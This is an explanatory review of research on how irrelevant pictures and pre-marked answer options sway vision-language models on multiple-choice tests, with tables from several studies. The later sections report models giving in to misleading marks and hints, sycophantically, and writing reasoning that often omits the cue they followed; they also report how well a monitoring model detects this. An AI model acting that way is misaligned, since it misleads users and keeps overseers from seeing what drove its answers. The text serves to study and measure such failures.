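# How irrelevant and misleading images affect vision-language models on multiple-choice tests

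## Background on vision-language models, multiple-choice tests and measures of distraction

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images, such as photographs, charts or screenshots, as well as text. It writes answers to a user's questions. Researchers often measure these models with multiple-choice tests because a program can check a chosen letter without judging free prose. They take the score as evidence of what a model knows or can work out. That evidence is less reliable if a holiday photograph attached to a chemistry question, or a highlight drawn over a wrong option, changes the model's answer.

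### How a picture reaches the language model

A common design for vision-language models has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The language model processes text as a sequence of words and word fragments, called tokens, and each token also has a vector. The connecting network converts the patch vectors into the format of the text vectors, and the results join the sequence as visual tokens.

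*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, encodes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens per image, whatever the image shows. A short multiple-choice question with four options often takes up fewer tokens.

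Other families differ in the details. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the language model's context like those of any other token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor whose connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

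An irrelevant image can change a model's answer because the language model processes the image and the text together. In the LLaVA-type model of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), visual tokens and text tokens form one sequence, with the visual tokens first, which passes through layers of self-attention. Self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors up to that point. The softmax formula for these weights in principle gives every earlier token a weight above zero. Training can make the weights of an unhelpful image very small, but the design does not remove the image from the calculation, and when two options are nearly tied, a small shift in the internal scores is enough to reverse their order.

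Training may not make those shares small. The training data for Qwen3-VL include large amounts of captioned images, documents with their figures, and questions about pictures. The pictures in such material are normally relevant to the text, so a model presumably gets little practice with irrelevant ones. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that current models have no way to determine, while answering, which of the two inputs a task requires. They list several narrower explanations from earlier work, including that training on images overwrites some of what a model had already learned, and that knowledge from pictures conflicts with knowledge from text.

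Text-only language models show a related effect, and it is not always harmful. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random text before a prompt slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. Related text, however, could help. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", but when a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, its top completions moved towards Spanish. The added sentence made it clear that the answer should be a language, without giving the answer itself.

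### Two earlier lines of research

The first visual question answering systems, in the mid-2010s, often made too little use of the picture. Similarly worded questions about photographs tend to have the same answer, so a system could score well by giving the usual one, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana, without locating the banana. Such a system exploits a language prior, which is the answer a model would predict from the wording and its general knowledge before using the picture.

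The other line of research began with text. Work from 2017 had misled reading-comprehension systems with added sentences. Building on it, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 school arithmetic problems. For instance, a problem about fairground tickets might include a sentence about somebody's shoe size. The researchers made many versions of each problem by varying the sentence's topic, the person it named and the size of its number.

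With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step working, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. For only 6% of the original problems, it solved every altered version that Shi and colleagues tried. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%. Shi and colleagues had chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so there were hardly any wrong answers that an added sentence could have corrected.

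These models dated from 2022. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial arithmetic problems so that they could control the distracting material exactly. They still found that it affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

### The four tests

Two tests that recur in this field, MMLU and Social IQa, began as pure text. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 25%. (MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has up to ten options per question and a chance level of about 10%.) Social IQa, introduced in *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), has 37,588 questions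 about everyday situations, such as what somebody who has just spilled food on the floor will want to do next. Each has three options, so chance is 33.3%. Lim and Lee (2024) later turned both tests into pictures of question pages in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*.

ScienceQA and MMMU both included images from the start, but in very different shares of their questions. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) drew ScienceQA's 21,208 questions from school science curricula. Only 48.7% of them come with an image, and some of those images merely illustrate the question. In *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) gathered 11,550 college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks, and 97.5% have an image in the question itself, often a diagram, a table or a medical scan.

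The experiments that make sense on a test depend on whether its questions were written to be used with images. MMLU questions are stated entirely in text, so a tester can add an unrelated photograph without changing the right answer. MMMU questions come with images, so removing the image is more informative. Only some ScienceQA questions need an image, so a tester can learn little about a model's use of images from its overall score without first separating those questions.

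### Three kinds of visual context

Experiments on distraction differ in what they add or change. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) added passages of text to questions about pictures and sorted the passages by the answer each would support on its own. A matching passage supports the right answer, a corrupted passage supports a particular wrong answer, and an irrelevant passage supports no answer. Pictures can be sorted the same way.

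An irrelevant image carries no information about the question's answer. Cai and colleagues attach either a real photograph unrelated to the question or a plain black or white canvas. The canvas is a useful control because, if it harms performance as much as the photograph does, the effect comes from the presence of visual tokens rather than their content. Testers also need to check that a distractor is irrelevant. Suppose a question asks how many cars are in one street scene and the tester adds a second street scene as a distraction. The model may then give a correct count of the cars in the wrong picture. To avoid this problem, *Back to the Question* (2026) rejects most candidate distractors that could support an answer by themselves.

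A misleading cue is something visible that points to a wrong answer, such as a highlight or a familiar background. One common form is the pre-marked option, an answer that the image shows as already chosen or emphasised. A misleading cue should draw errors towards the answer it indicates, whereas an irrelevant image gives no reason to expect one wrong answer over another.

Changes of presentation alter the font, layout or medium but keep the content. The largest such change is from text mode, where the model receives the question as typed text, to image mode, where it receives a picture of the same question. A lower score in image mode may come from misread words rather than distraction. A change that singles out one option is a cue, as when Lim and Lee doubled the size of one option. Doubling the size of all four options would be a change of presentation.

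### Measures, with a worked example

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy in the plain condition minus accuracy in the changed condition, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the plain condition that the model gets wrong once the tester adds the context. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The tester then adds an irrelevant image to each question, and 10 right answers turn wrong while 6 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy drops by 4 percentage points, from 70% to 66%, and the flip rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

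| | Right with added context | Wrong with added context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the plain condition | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong in the plain condition | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Accuracy falls 4 points, from 70% to 66%. The flip rate is 10/70, or 14.3%. At least 16 answers changed, and possibly as many as 40, because each of the 24 questions that stayed wrong may have moved from one wrong option to another. Cai and colleagues' measure includes those moves because it counts any change of answer.

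The accuracy drop measures only the difference between losses and gains, not how many answers changed. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the added context and 66 with it. The context could have turned 4 right answers wrong and corrected none, or turned 34 right answers wrong and corrected all 30 wrong ones. The drop is 4 points in both cases, but the flip rate, the share of originally right answers that turn wrong, is 5.7% in the first and 48.6% in the second. Normalized accuracy, which Shi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues report, has the same limitation because it divides the new accuracy by the old, giving 66/70, or 94.3%, in both cases.

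At least with text, gains on some questions do cancel losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, invented words before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was unchanged to one decimal place, but its chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 19.7 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. The questions with large drops also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so a tester could not have predicted them from another model's failures.

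One weakness of the flip rate is that it counts lucky guesses as right answers. Suppose the model in the example can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 40. It gets about 10 of those right by luck, for a total of 70. If it guesses afresh on a second run with no added context, about 7.5 of the lucky answers turn wrong and about 7.5 of the unlucky ones turn right. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the flip rate is 7.5/70, or 10.7%. Guessing alone could therefore account for most of a 14.3% flip rate.

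Zhang and colleagues handle this by asking each question 20 times without context, estimating from those answers how much change would appear by chance, and subtracting it; the 19.7 points above are what remains. The problem is a live one for recent models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the answer options with merely repeating the question, and for only one model in that comparison, gpt-6-luna, did reordering change clearly more answers. (Its own "flip rate" makes no use of the correct answers and is a different quantity from the one defined here.)

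Any longer prompt might change a model's answer, and repeating the question does not rule this out. *MoGround* (2026), which measures how captions distract models from pictures, computes the flip rate on the questions that a model answers correctly from the picture alone. It then replaces the caption with another picture's caption, the original words in scrambled order, or neutral filler of equal length. In all seven models, the original caption caused the most flips and the filler the fewest, which is good evidence that the caption's content matters as well as its length.

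The natural way to measure the effect of pre-marking an option is to compare how often a model chooses that option when it is marked and when nothing is marked. Accuracy can miss this effect entirely, because the mark helps on questions where the marked option is correct. When Lim and Lee marked option D on every question, GPT-4o-mini's share of D answers rose from 17.71% to 41.29%, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 72.08% to 73.62%.

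Blind accuracy is accuracy on picture questions when the tester withholds the picture. On a multiple-choice test, blind accuracy well above chance means that the wording, the options or memorised material give some answers away, as happens on several current benchmarks. Text tests have the same problem. When Sap and colleagues removed both the situation and the question from Social IQa, leaving only the options, a language model trained on the test's training questions still chose correctly 45.5% of the time, against a chance level of 33.3%.

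Blind scores depend on whether a model guesses or declines to answer. Deng and colleagues replaced the pictures in VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, with unrelated Wikipedia passages. The open model Molmo-7B-D answered 35.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.33% when it had the pictures, and GPT-4o answered 18.67%, compared with 78.39%. VQAv2 has no fixed options, and a model scores nothing when it replies that it cannot tell, so GPT-4o may have scored lower because it declined more often, not because it has a weaker language prior. A high blind score also doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture when it has one, because some questions can be answered from either the wording or the picture.

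## Answer options marked in advance in visual versions of MMLU and Social IQa

In 2024, Lim and Lee tested whether vision-language models favour options marked in advance, a tendency they called "agreeableness bias". Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so their results are now only of historical interest. Their design raises questions that are still open, such as whether a model that follows such a mark is making a mistake.

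### The images and the marks

Lim and Lee laid out each question and its options as a web page and converted the page to an image, 560 by 640 pixels for MMLU and 800 by 600 for Social IQa. Each question had a neutral version and one version per option with that option marked, making five images per MMLU question and four per Social IQa question. Because the neutral version is also an image, differences in accuracy between the versions don't include any loss caused by presenting the question as an image.

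Lim and Lee used four kinds of mark, two for each test. On MMLU, they either filled in the bubble beside an option and coloured its text, or only doubled the option's font size. On Social IQa, they used either a filled bubble with a yellow highlight or an imitation of an ordinary web page, with black text on a light background and a light blue highlight over one option.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open model LLaVA-1.5 on the MMLU images. They report Social IQa choices for the first three. For GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-1.5, they also recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

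### Results on MMLU

The table gives Lim and Lee's MMLU results in per cent. Each cell shows how often the model chose that option in the neutral version, then how often it chose that option when it was marked, and in brackets the model's score with the mark.

| Model | Neutral score | A marked | B marked | C marked | D marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.0 | 17.2 → 47.2 (57.0) | 18.6 → 55.1 (62.3) | 27.8 → 72.7 (49.8) | 36.5 → 72.7 (51.7) |
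| GPT-4o-mini | 72.1 | 19.0 → 32.5 (67.2) | 34.6 → 45.7 (63.7) | 28.8 → 42.5 (62.9) | 17.7 → 41.3 (73.6) |
| Claude Haiku | 64 | 14 → 18 (64) | 24 → 30 (57) | 25 → 45 (60) | 28 → 49 (59) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 27.2 → 27.0 (50.2) | 27.0 → 27.0 (48.3) | 24.5 → 22.8 (52.1) | 21.3 → 22.4 (49.3) |

Gemini's answers shifted the most. When C was marked, Gemini chose it on 72.7% of the questions, up from 27.8%, and its score fell by 23 points. GPT-4o-mini's shifts ranged from 11 to 24 points. Marking A or B hardly changed Claude Haiku's answers, but the model chose C and D about 20 points more often when they were marked.

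LLaVA's results changed little, and the changes did not follow the marks. Its average probability rose most for option D whichever option was marked, except that C and D tied when A was marked. LLaVA may have resisted the marks or failed to register them. Its score of 50.2%, twice the chance level, shows that it could read many of the questions, but a model can read words without detecting their colour. Asking it which option was marked would have distinguished between these explanations, but Lim and Lee report no such check.

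### Social IQa and the unbalanced answer key

On Social IQa, the format of the mark greatly affected one model. The table follows the same pattern as the previous one.

| Model and format | Neutral score | A marked | B marked | C marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, web page | 75 | 23 → 29 (72) | 30 → 37 (74) | 47 → 62 (63) |
| Claude Haiku, yellow | 76 | 24 → 66 (52) | 29 → 94 (37) | 47 → 100 (44) |
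| Gemini 1.5 Flash, web page | 73.4 | 25.4 → 55.3 (67.7) | 28.7 → 71.6 (59.0) | 45.9 → 68.9 (64.7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, yellow | 76.6 | 21.2 → 43.6 (69.5) | 32.8 → 74.3 (53.0) | 46.0 → 75.6 (65.1) |
| GPT-4o-mini, web page | 86.7 | 30.0 → 38.0 (88.0) | 33.3 → 39.7 (86.3) | 36.7 → 50.0 (76.7) |
| GPT-4o-mini, yellow | 82.7 | 25.7 → 34.2 (76.8) | 35.0 → 44.0 (77.0) | 39.3 → 56.0 (76.9) |

Claude Haiku chose the marked option 6 to 15 points more often with the web-page highlight than in the neutral version, and 42 to 65 points more often with the yellow highlight. When C was highlighted in yellow, it chose C every time.

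Because Claude always chose C in that last result, its score of 44% means that C was the correct answer to 44% of its questions. If the correct answers had been spread evenly across the three options, C would have been correct on 33.3%. With B marked, Claude chose B on 94% of the questions and scored 37%. At most 6 of those 37 percentage points can have come from other options, so B was correct on at least 31% of the questions. If the questions were the same in every version, A was correct on at most 25%.

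An uneven key matters because it changes what a fall in the score means. Suppose a model follows the mark on a fraction *f* of the questions and answers the rest as it would have done anyway, with accuracy *a*. Suppose too that the marked option is correct on a fraction *p* of the questions, and that the model follows right and wrong marks equally often. Its new score is then

*fp* + (1 − *f*)*a*,

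and the accuracy drop is *f*(*a* − *p*). For Claude, with *a* at 76%, following every mark on C costs 76 − 44 = 32 points. Following every mark on A would cost at least 76 − 25 = 51 points, although the model's behaviour would be exactly the same. The score therefore cannot show on its own which mark had the stronger effect.

By the same formula, Gemini must have followed the mark on about 62% of the MMLU questions for its share of C answers to rise from 27.8% to 72.7%. If C was correct on a quarter of the questions, Gemini's score should have fallen by about 30 points, but it fell by 23. Either C was correct more often than that, or Gemini was more likely to follow the mark on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

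### Weaknesses in the design

Lim and Lee's abstract describes showing models questions "which they initially answer correctly" and then the marked versions, but their tables cover all the questions. The neutral scores range from 50% to 87%, and they would all be 100% if the tables included only questions first answered correctly. Some of the shift towards marked options therefore happened on questions the models had initially answered wrongly. The tables do not report the flip rate, meaning how often models abandon a correct answer once an option is marked, which is the right measure for testing whether marks override correct answers.

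In one case, the figures give a lower bound on the flip rate. Claude answered 76% of the Social IQa questions correctly in the neutral version of the yellow format. When it chose C for every question, it could be right only on the 44% whose correct answer was C. At least 32 of every 76 right answers therefore became wrong, a flip rate of at least 42%, which is far too high for guessing to explain.

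The samples may also be small. The tables do not state their size, but Claude's percentages are all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 questions, while GPT-4o-mini's on MMLU fit a set of about 960. The models may therefore have answered different sets of questions, which weakens comparisons between them. A score of 64% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Testing the same questions in each version narrows the margin for a change, but Claude's falls of 4 to 7 points on MMLU could still be chance. Its 20-point shifts towards C and D are much harder to explain that way. (Claude's four neutral MMLU shares also add up to only 91%, so it presumably gave no usable letter on the rest.)

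The table lists LLaVA's change for option D as −1.10 points, but the sign is wrong, since the share rose from 21.3% to 22.4%. The other three options fell by an average of 0.37 points each, which is consistent with a rise for D. The error does not alter the conclusion that LLaVA's answers barely changed.

A bigger gap is that Lim and Lee show the effect of doubling an option's font size only in a graph of GPT-4o-mini's answer probabilities, without reporting the model's choices or scores. In that graph, the letter of the enlarged option gained most. The contrast between the two Social IQa formats supports Lim and Lee's claim that visual design matters. But the formats differ in both the highlight colour and the styling of the whole page, so we can't tell which difference made Claude follow the yellow highlight so much more often.

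### Preferences for particular options

On MMLU, marking C or D generally had a stronger effect than marking A or B. Lim and Lee suspected that this was related to option-position preference, a model's tendency to favour certain positions in the list regardless of the question.

Vision-language models' habit of favouring certain answer letters or positions is well documented. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) wrote 63,894 questions that ask for the right description of a picture, such as one of a bird or an aircraft. They spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters and made the wrong options easy, moderately hard or very hard to tell from the right one. They listed the options in the order ABCD and again as DCBA. A model that favours the letter A should keep favouring it when it moves to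 the bottom of the list, while a model that favours the top place should switch to D.

On easy questions, the three models tested chose each letter in roughly the right proportion, but on hard questions they showed preferences. LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it was correct, regardless of where A appeared in the list. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was influenced by both letter and position, and chose D far too often when D came first. InternVL2.5-8B favoured A only slightly. Models seem to default to a preferred letter or position when they cannot tell the options apart, and the preference varies by model.

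More recent models also pick some options more often than others. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven of them, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to pick at random among equivalent options. When all four options were empty, most of the models picked C more often than any other option.

How far does this explain Lim and Lee's result? Gemini fits fairly well. Even in the neutral version it chose D on 36.5% of the questions and C on 27.8%, so on questions where it was unsure, C or D may often have been close to winning already, and a mark needed to do less. The raw shifts even understate the difference, because an option that is already popular has less room to grow. A mark on A won over 36% of the questions on which Gemini had not chosen A, while for D the figure was 57%. (Both are net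 figures.)

GPT-4o-mini does not fit this pattern, because D was its least popular option in the neutral version, yet a mark on D had the largest effect of the four. If a quarter of the correct answers were D, GPT-4o-mini must have missed several of them in the neutral version. The mark could have corrected those, which would also explain why its score rose slightly. This is only a guess without the answers to individual questions.

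A tester can screen out both the preferences and the questions never answered correctly before adding any mark. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for typed MMLU questions. It keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly and still favours the correct text after the researchers swap its letter, and then its place, with those of each wrong option in turn. This removes questions the model gets right only because it favours the letter C, for example. The last step keeps only questions on which a user's opinion can lead the model to a wrong answer. The resulting set is suited to studying how models give in, but it can't be used to measure how often they do.

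### Whether following a mark is an error

A filled bubble normally marks an answer, which may be the user's own, an earlier test taker's, or the official one. A model that sees only one question at a time cannot know that Lim and Lee marked every option in turn. On this view, the experiment measures a sensible response to information, which it is unfair to call a bias.

This defence depends on how sure the model is of its own answer. Suppose a model is 60% sure of A and thinks the other three options equally likely, at 13.3% each. It then sees that C is marked, and assumes that whoever made the mark picks the correct option 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. To update, it multiplies each option's probability by the chance that C would be marked if that option were correct. This gives 0.06 for A (0.6 × 0.1), 0.093 for C (0.133 × 0.7) and 0.013 for each of the others. Dividing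 by the total gives C a probability of 52% and A only 33%, so the model should switch. If it had been 95% sure of A, C would reach only 11%, and it should keep its answer. Under these assumptions, the model should switch if it is less than 70% sure of A, which is the same as the marker's accuracy.

Unless a mark is an official answer key, it is reasonable for a model to follow it only when in doubt. Claude chose C on every question under the yellow highlight, and these must have included questions on which it had been nearly certain. Gemini's behavior on MMLU may be more reasonable, if it followed the mark mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Lim and Lee do not sort their results by the model's initial confidence, which would test this directly.

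The usual reply to the defence is that the model's task was to give the correct answer. A pupil who photographs a completed worksheet and asks for the answers needs a model that can disagree with the filled bubbles. But this reply works only if the model was asked something like "Which option is correct?" rather than "What is the answer on this sheet?" Lim and Lee do not print the prompt in their paper, although they have published their code.

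Some later experiments suggest that models treat marks as information. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, added typed hints to mathematics problems shown as pictures. A wrong answer credited to a Stanford professor swayed the models more than one suggested by the user, as one would expect if they gave weight to the source. In the random-choice tests of Zheng and colleagues, all seven models overwhelmingly chose the item labelled "Recommended", while selecting an option by default had a weaker effect.

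Other results count against this explanation. In *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon in a picture. It answered all 49 questions correctly without a hint, but when a typed hint pointed to the wrong colour, it gave the hinted answer on 43 of them. The number was still 43 when the researchers changed the hint to say that it came from an earlier annotator and might be incorrect. Lim and Lee also found that doubling an option's font size raised its probability, although a larger font is hard to read as anybody's answer.

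Zheng and colleagues report a fainter cue. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four roses that were identical except for a slight blur on one, which people do not notice without careful comparison. The model picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and in all 50 in Chinese. However, the blurred rose was third of the four, and models often pick the third option, so its position may have contributed to the result. Lim and Lee avoided this problem by marking every option in turn.

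### Newer models

No published study appears to have rerun Lim and Lee's tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is an experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, in which models answered questions about the contents of a picture, whereas Lim and Lee presented the test questions themselves as images. Rahimiakbar and colleagues added marks to each image that endorsed one wrong option. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the marks, which fixes the main flaw in the 2024 tables. One task was to name the colours of polygons, and another used everyday photographs with recoloured objects. The table shows how often each model switched to the endorsed wrong answer when the marks were the only cue.

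| Model | Polygons | Recoloured photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 19 of 68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 0 of 45 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 12 of 41 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 26 |

The newer Qwen model switched to the marked answer much less often than the older one. But InternVL3.5, from 2025, switched almost every time on the polygons, so recent training does not guarantee resistance to the marks. All four models followed the marks far less on photographs than on polygons. The models are small, and some of the samples are tiny.

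On all 100 polygon questions, including those it first got wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50% without marks, 91% when the marks indicated the correct option and 4% when they indicated a wrong one. Reporting the last two scores separately shows how much right marks help and wrong marks hurt, which Lim and Lee's scores can't show because they average over both.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested three recent commercial models, but they combined the image marks with a typed hint, so the results do not show the effect of the marks alone. On the polygons, GPT-6 Luna chose the wrong answer that the cues pointed to on 12 of 34 questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 15 of 36 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 20 of 42. On the recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on none of 48 questions and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 49. But on questions comparing the style or similarity of pictures, GPT-6 Luna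 followed them on 19 of 22 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 19 of 21. Those questions have only two options, so some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses, and any wrong answer counts as following the cues. Even so, both models followed the cues almost never on one task and almost always on another, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

Suggestions may often work similarly in images and in typed text. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues moved their hints from the typed prompt into the image, most had about the same effect. The exception was a subtle hint, a line of debugging output that seemed to reveal the rewarded answer. It had almost no effect on most of the models as typed text, but it shifted answers when it was in the image. Typed suggestions are also easier to study. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)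 presents each question once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measures both the change in the odds of B and whether the top answer changes. Adding that typed version to Lim and Lee's design would show how much of their effect comes from the suggestion itself and how much from the visual form.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the mark

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning said "option C is highlighted, so I will choose it", a user could see that the marking had influenced the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) points out that most work on sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) in vision-language models has looked only at the final answer. Several experiments, however, have examined the reasoning.

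*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint naming an answer, asterisks around one option (similar to the filled bubble, but in text) and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left or right positions. Each cue had two versions, one pointing to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. When a model's answer changed with the cue, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or never mentioned it.

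Responses from ordinary models, and from those trained to reason by imitating written examples, almost never mentioned using a cue. Responses from models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did so much more often. These models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even their responses mentioned visual cues less often than typed ones, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the left-right position. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of cues.

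Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. When models sorted birds into land and water species, they often cited the background, which is at least relevant to where a bird lives. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, the person's gender affected the accuracy of most models, but almost none cited it. If so, models might well mention relying on a filled bubble but not on an enlarged font. The researchers say they have no theory to explain the difference.

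In later experiments, models differed in how often they mentioned the image marks. On the polygons, Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the marks in 4 of the 44 cases where it followed them, and InternVL3.5-8B did so in 27 of 31. When marks and a typed hint appeared together, GPT-6 Luna mentioned neither in any of its 19 errors on the picture-comparison questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mentioned at least one in all 20 of its errors on the polygons. Another language model labelled the answers, and it agreed with human readers in 54 of 55 sampled cases for image marks.

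Mentioning a cue does not mean that a model resists it. Adding a wrong typed hint to the marks raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors from 44 to 49 out of 50, while the number of errors explained without mentioning a cue fell from 40 to 6. Of the explanations for the 49 errors, 35 mentioned only the hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. Most explanations that mentioned the hint therefore did not disclose that the picture also contained a cue.

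A reader also needs to know what to look for to detect a hint's influence in a model's reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning behind answers to problems with a misleading typed hint. The second model could often detect the hint's influence on Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length when it was told that a hint might be present. It did worse with these models when asked only whether the answer was based mainly on text or on the picture, because their long explanations included the hint in what looked like an analysis of the diagram.

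Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the models to state their visual evidence and mention any cues before answering, but this did not solve the problem either. On 40 polygon questions with marks and a typed hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then mentioned a cue every time it answered wrongly, but it made 39 errors both with and without the instruction. On 65 recoloured photographs, its error rate was 83% without the instruction and 95% with it.

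## An irrelevant picture attached to an MMLU question

Cai and colleagues attached pictures to multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from the text alone. They used 5,469 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science with four options per question. An unrelated photograph lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1 point in the newest and largest models, and by up to about 5 points in some others. App screenshots lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much more, from 69.3% to 57.0%.

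### Changing only the picture

The researchers paired each question with a default image of random pixels. They then replaced that image with a black canvas, a white canvas, an unrelated photograph or an unrelated app screenshot, leaving the question and options unchanged. Such a replacement is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(*X* = *x*′), where *X* is the image and *x*′ is the new one.

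Let *a* be the option to which the model gives the highest probability before the replacement, and *a*′ the option to which it gives the highest probability afterwards. The causal effect on that question is 1 if *a* and *a*′ differ and 0 if they are the same, so the average over all questions is the share of answers that changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the new picture must have caused these changes, because nothing else in the input changed.

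The tables give only accuracy, so they can establish only a minimum for the share of answers that changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell 12.3 points with screenshots, so at least 12.3% of its answers changed, or about 670 of the 5,469. Its flip rate was at least 12.3/69.3, or 17.7%. Replacing one random-pixel image with another would measure how many answers change regardless of what the new picture shows.

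### Accuracy with each kind of picture

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the three models that Cai and colleagues tested with every kind of picture.

| Model and test | Random pixels | Black | White | Photograph | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B, MMLU | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMLU | 46.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMLU | 69.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
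| InstructBLIP-7B, OpenBookQA | 50.8 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 46.2 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OpenBookQA | 62.4 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 56.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OpenBookQA | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 77.5 | 69.3 |

These figures come from the appendix because a table in the main text of the January 2026 revision labels OpenBookQA results as MMLU.

Black and white canvases made almost no difference compared with random pixels, so the content of the photographs and screenshots must have caused most of the harm. With screenshots, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 1.5 points on MMLU but 12.2 points on OpenBookQA, where it knew more of the answers, so the small MMLU loss doesn't show that it is robust. InstructBLIP-7B started only 10 points above chance on MMLU, so it had few well-founded answers to lose.

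It is unclear why screenshots do more harm than photographs. Screenshots contain words, which may compete with the words of the question. Qwen2.5-VL also converts a large screenshot into more visual tokens than a small photograph, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the same number for every image. But longer input alone is probably not the reason. *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces words in typed questions with pictures, tested the effect of longer input and found that accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only score.

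A second table in the appendix covers 15 models but leaves out screenshots. Here is a selection from it.

| Model | MMLU, random pixels → photograph | OpenBookQA, random pixels → photograph | OpenBookQA, white canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 39.1 → 36.9 | 46.3 → 36.2 | 45.3 |
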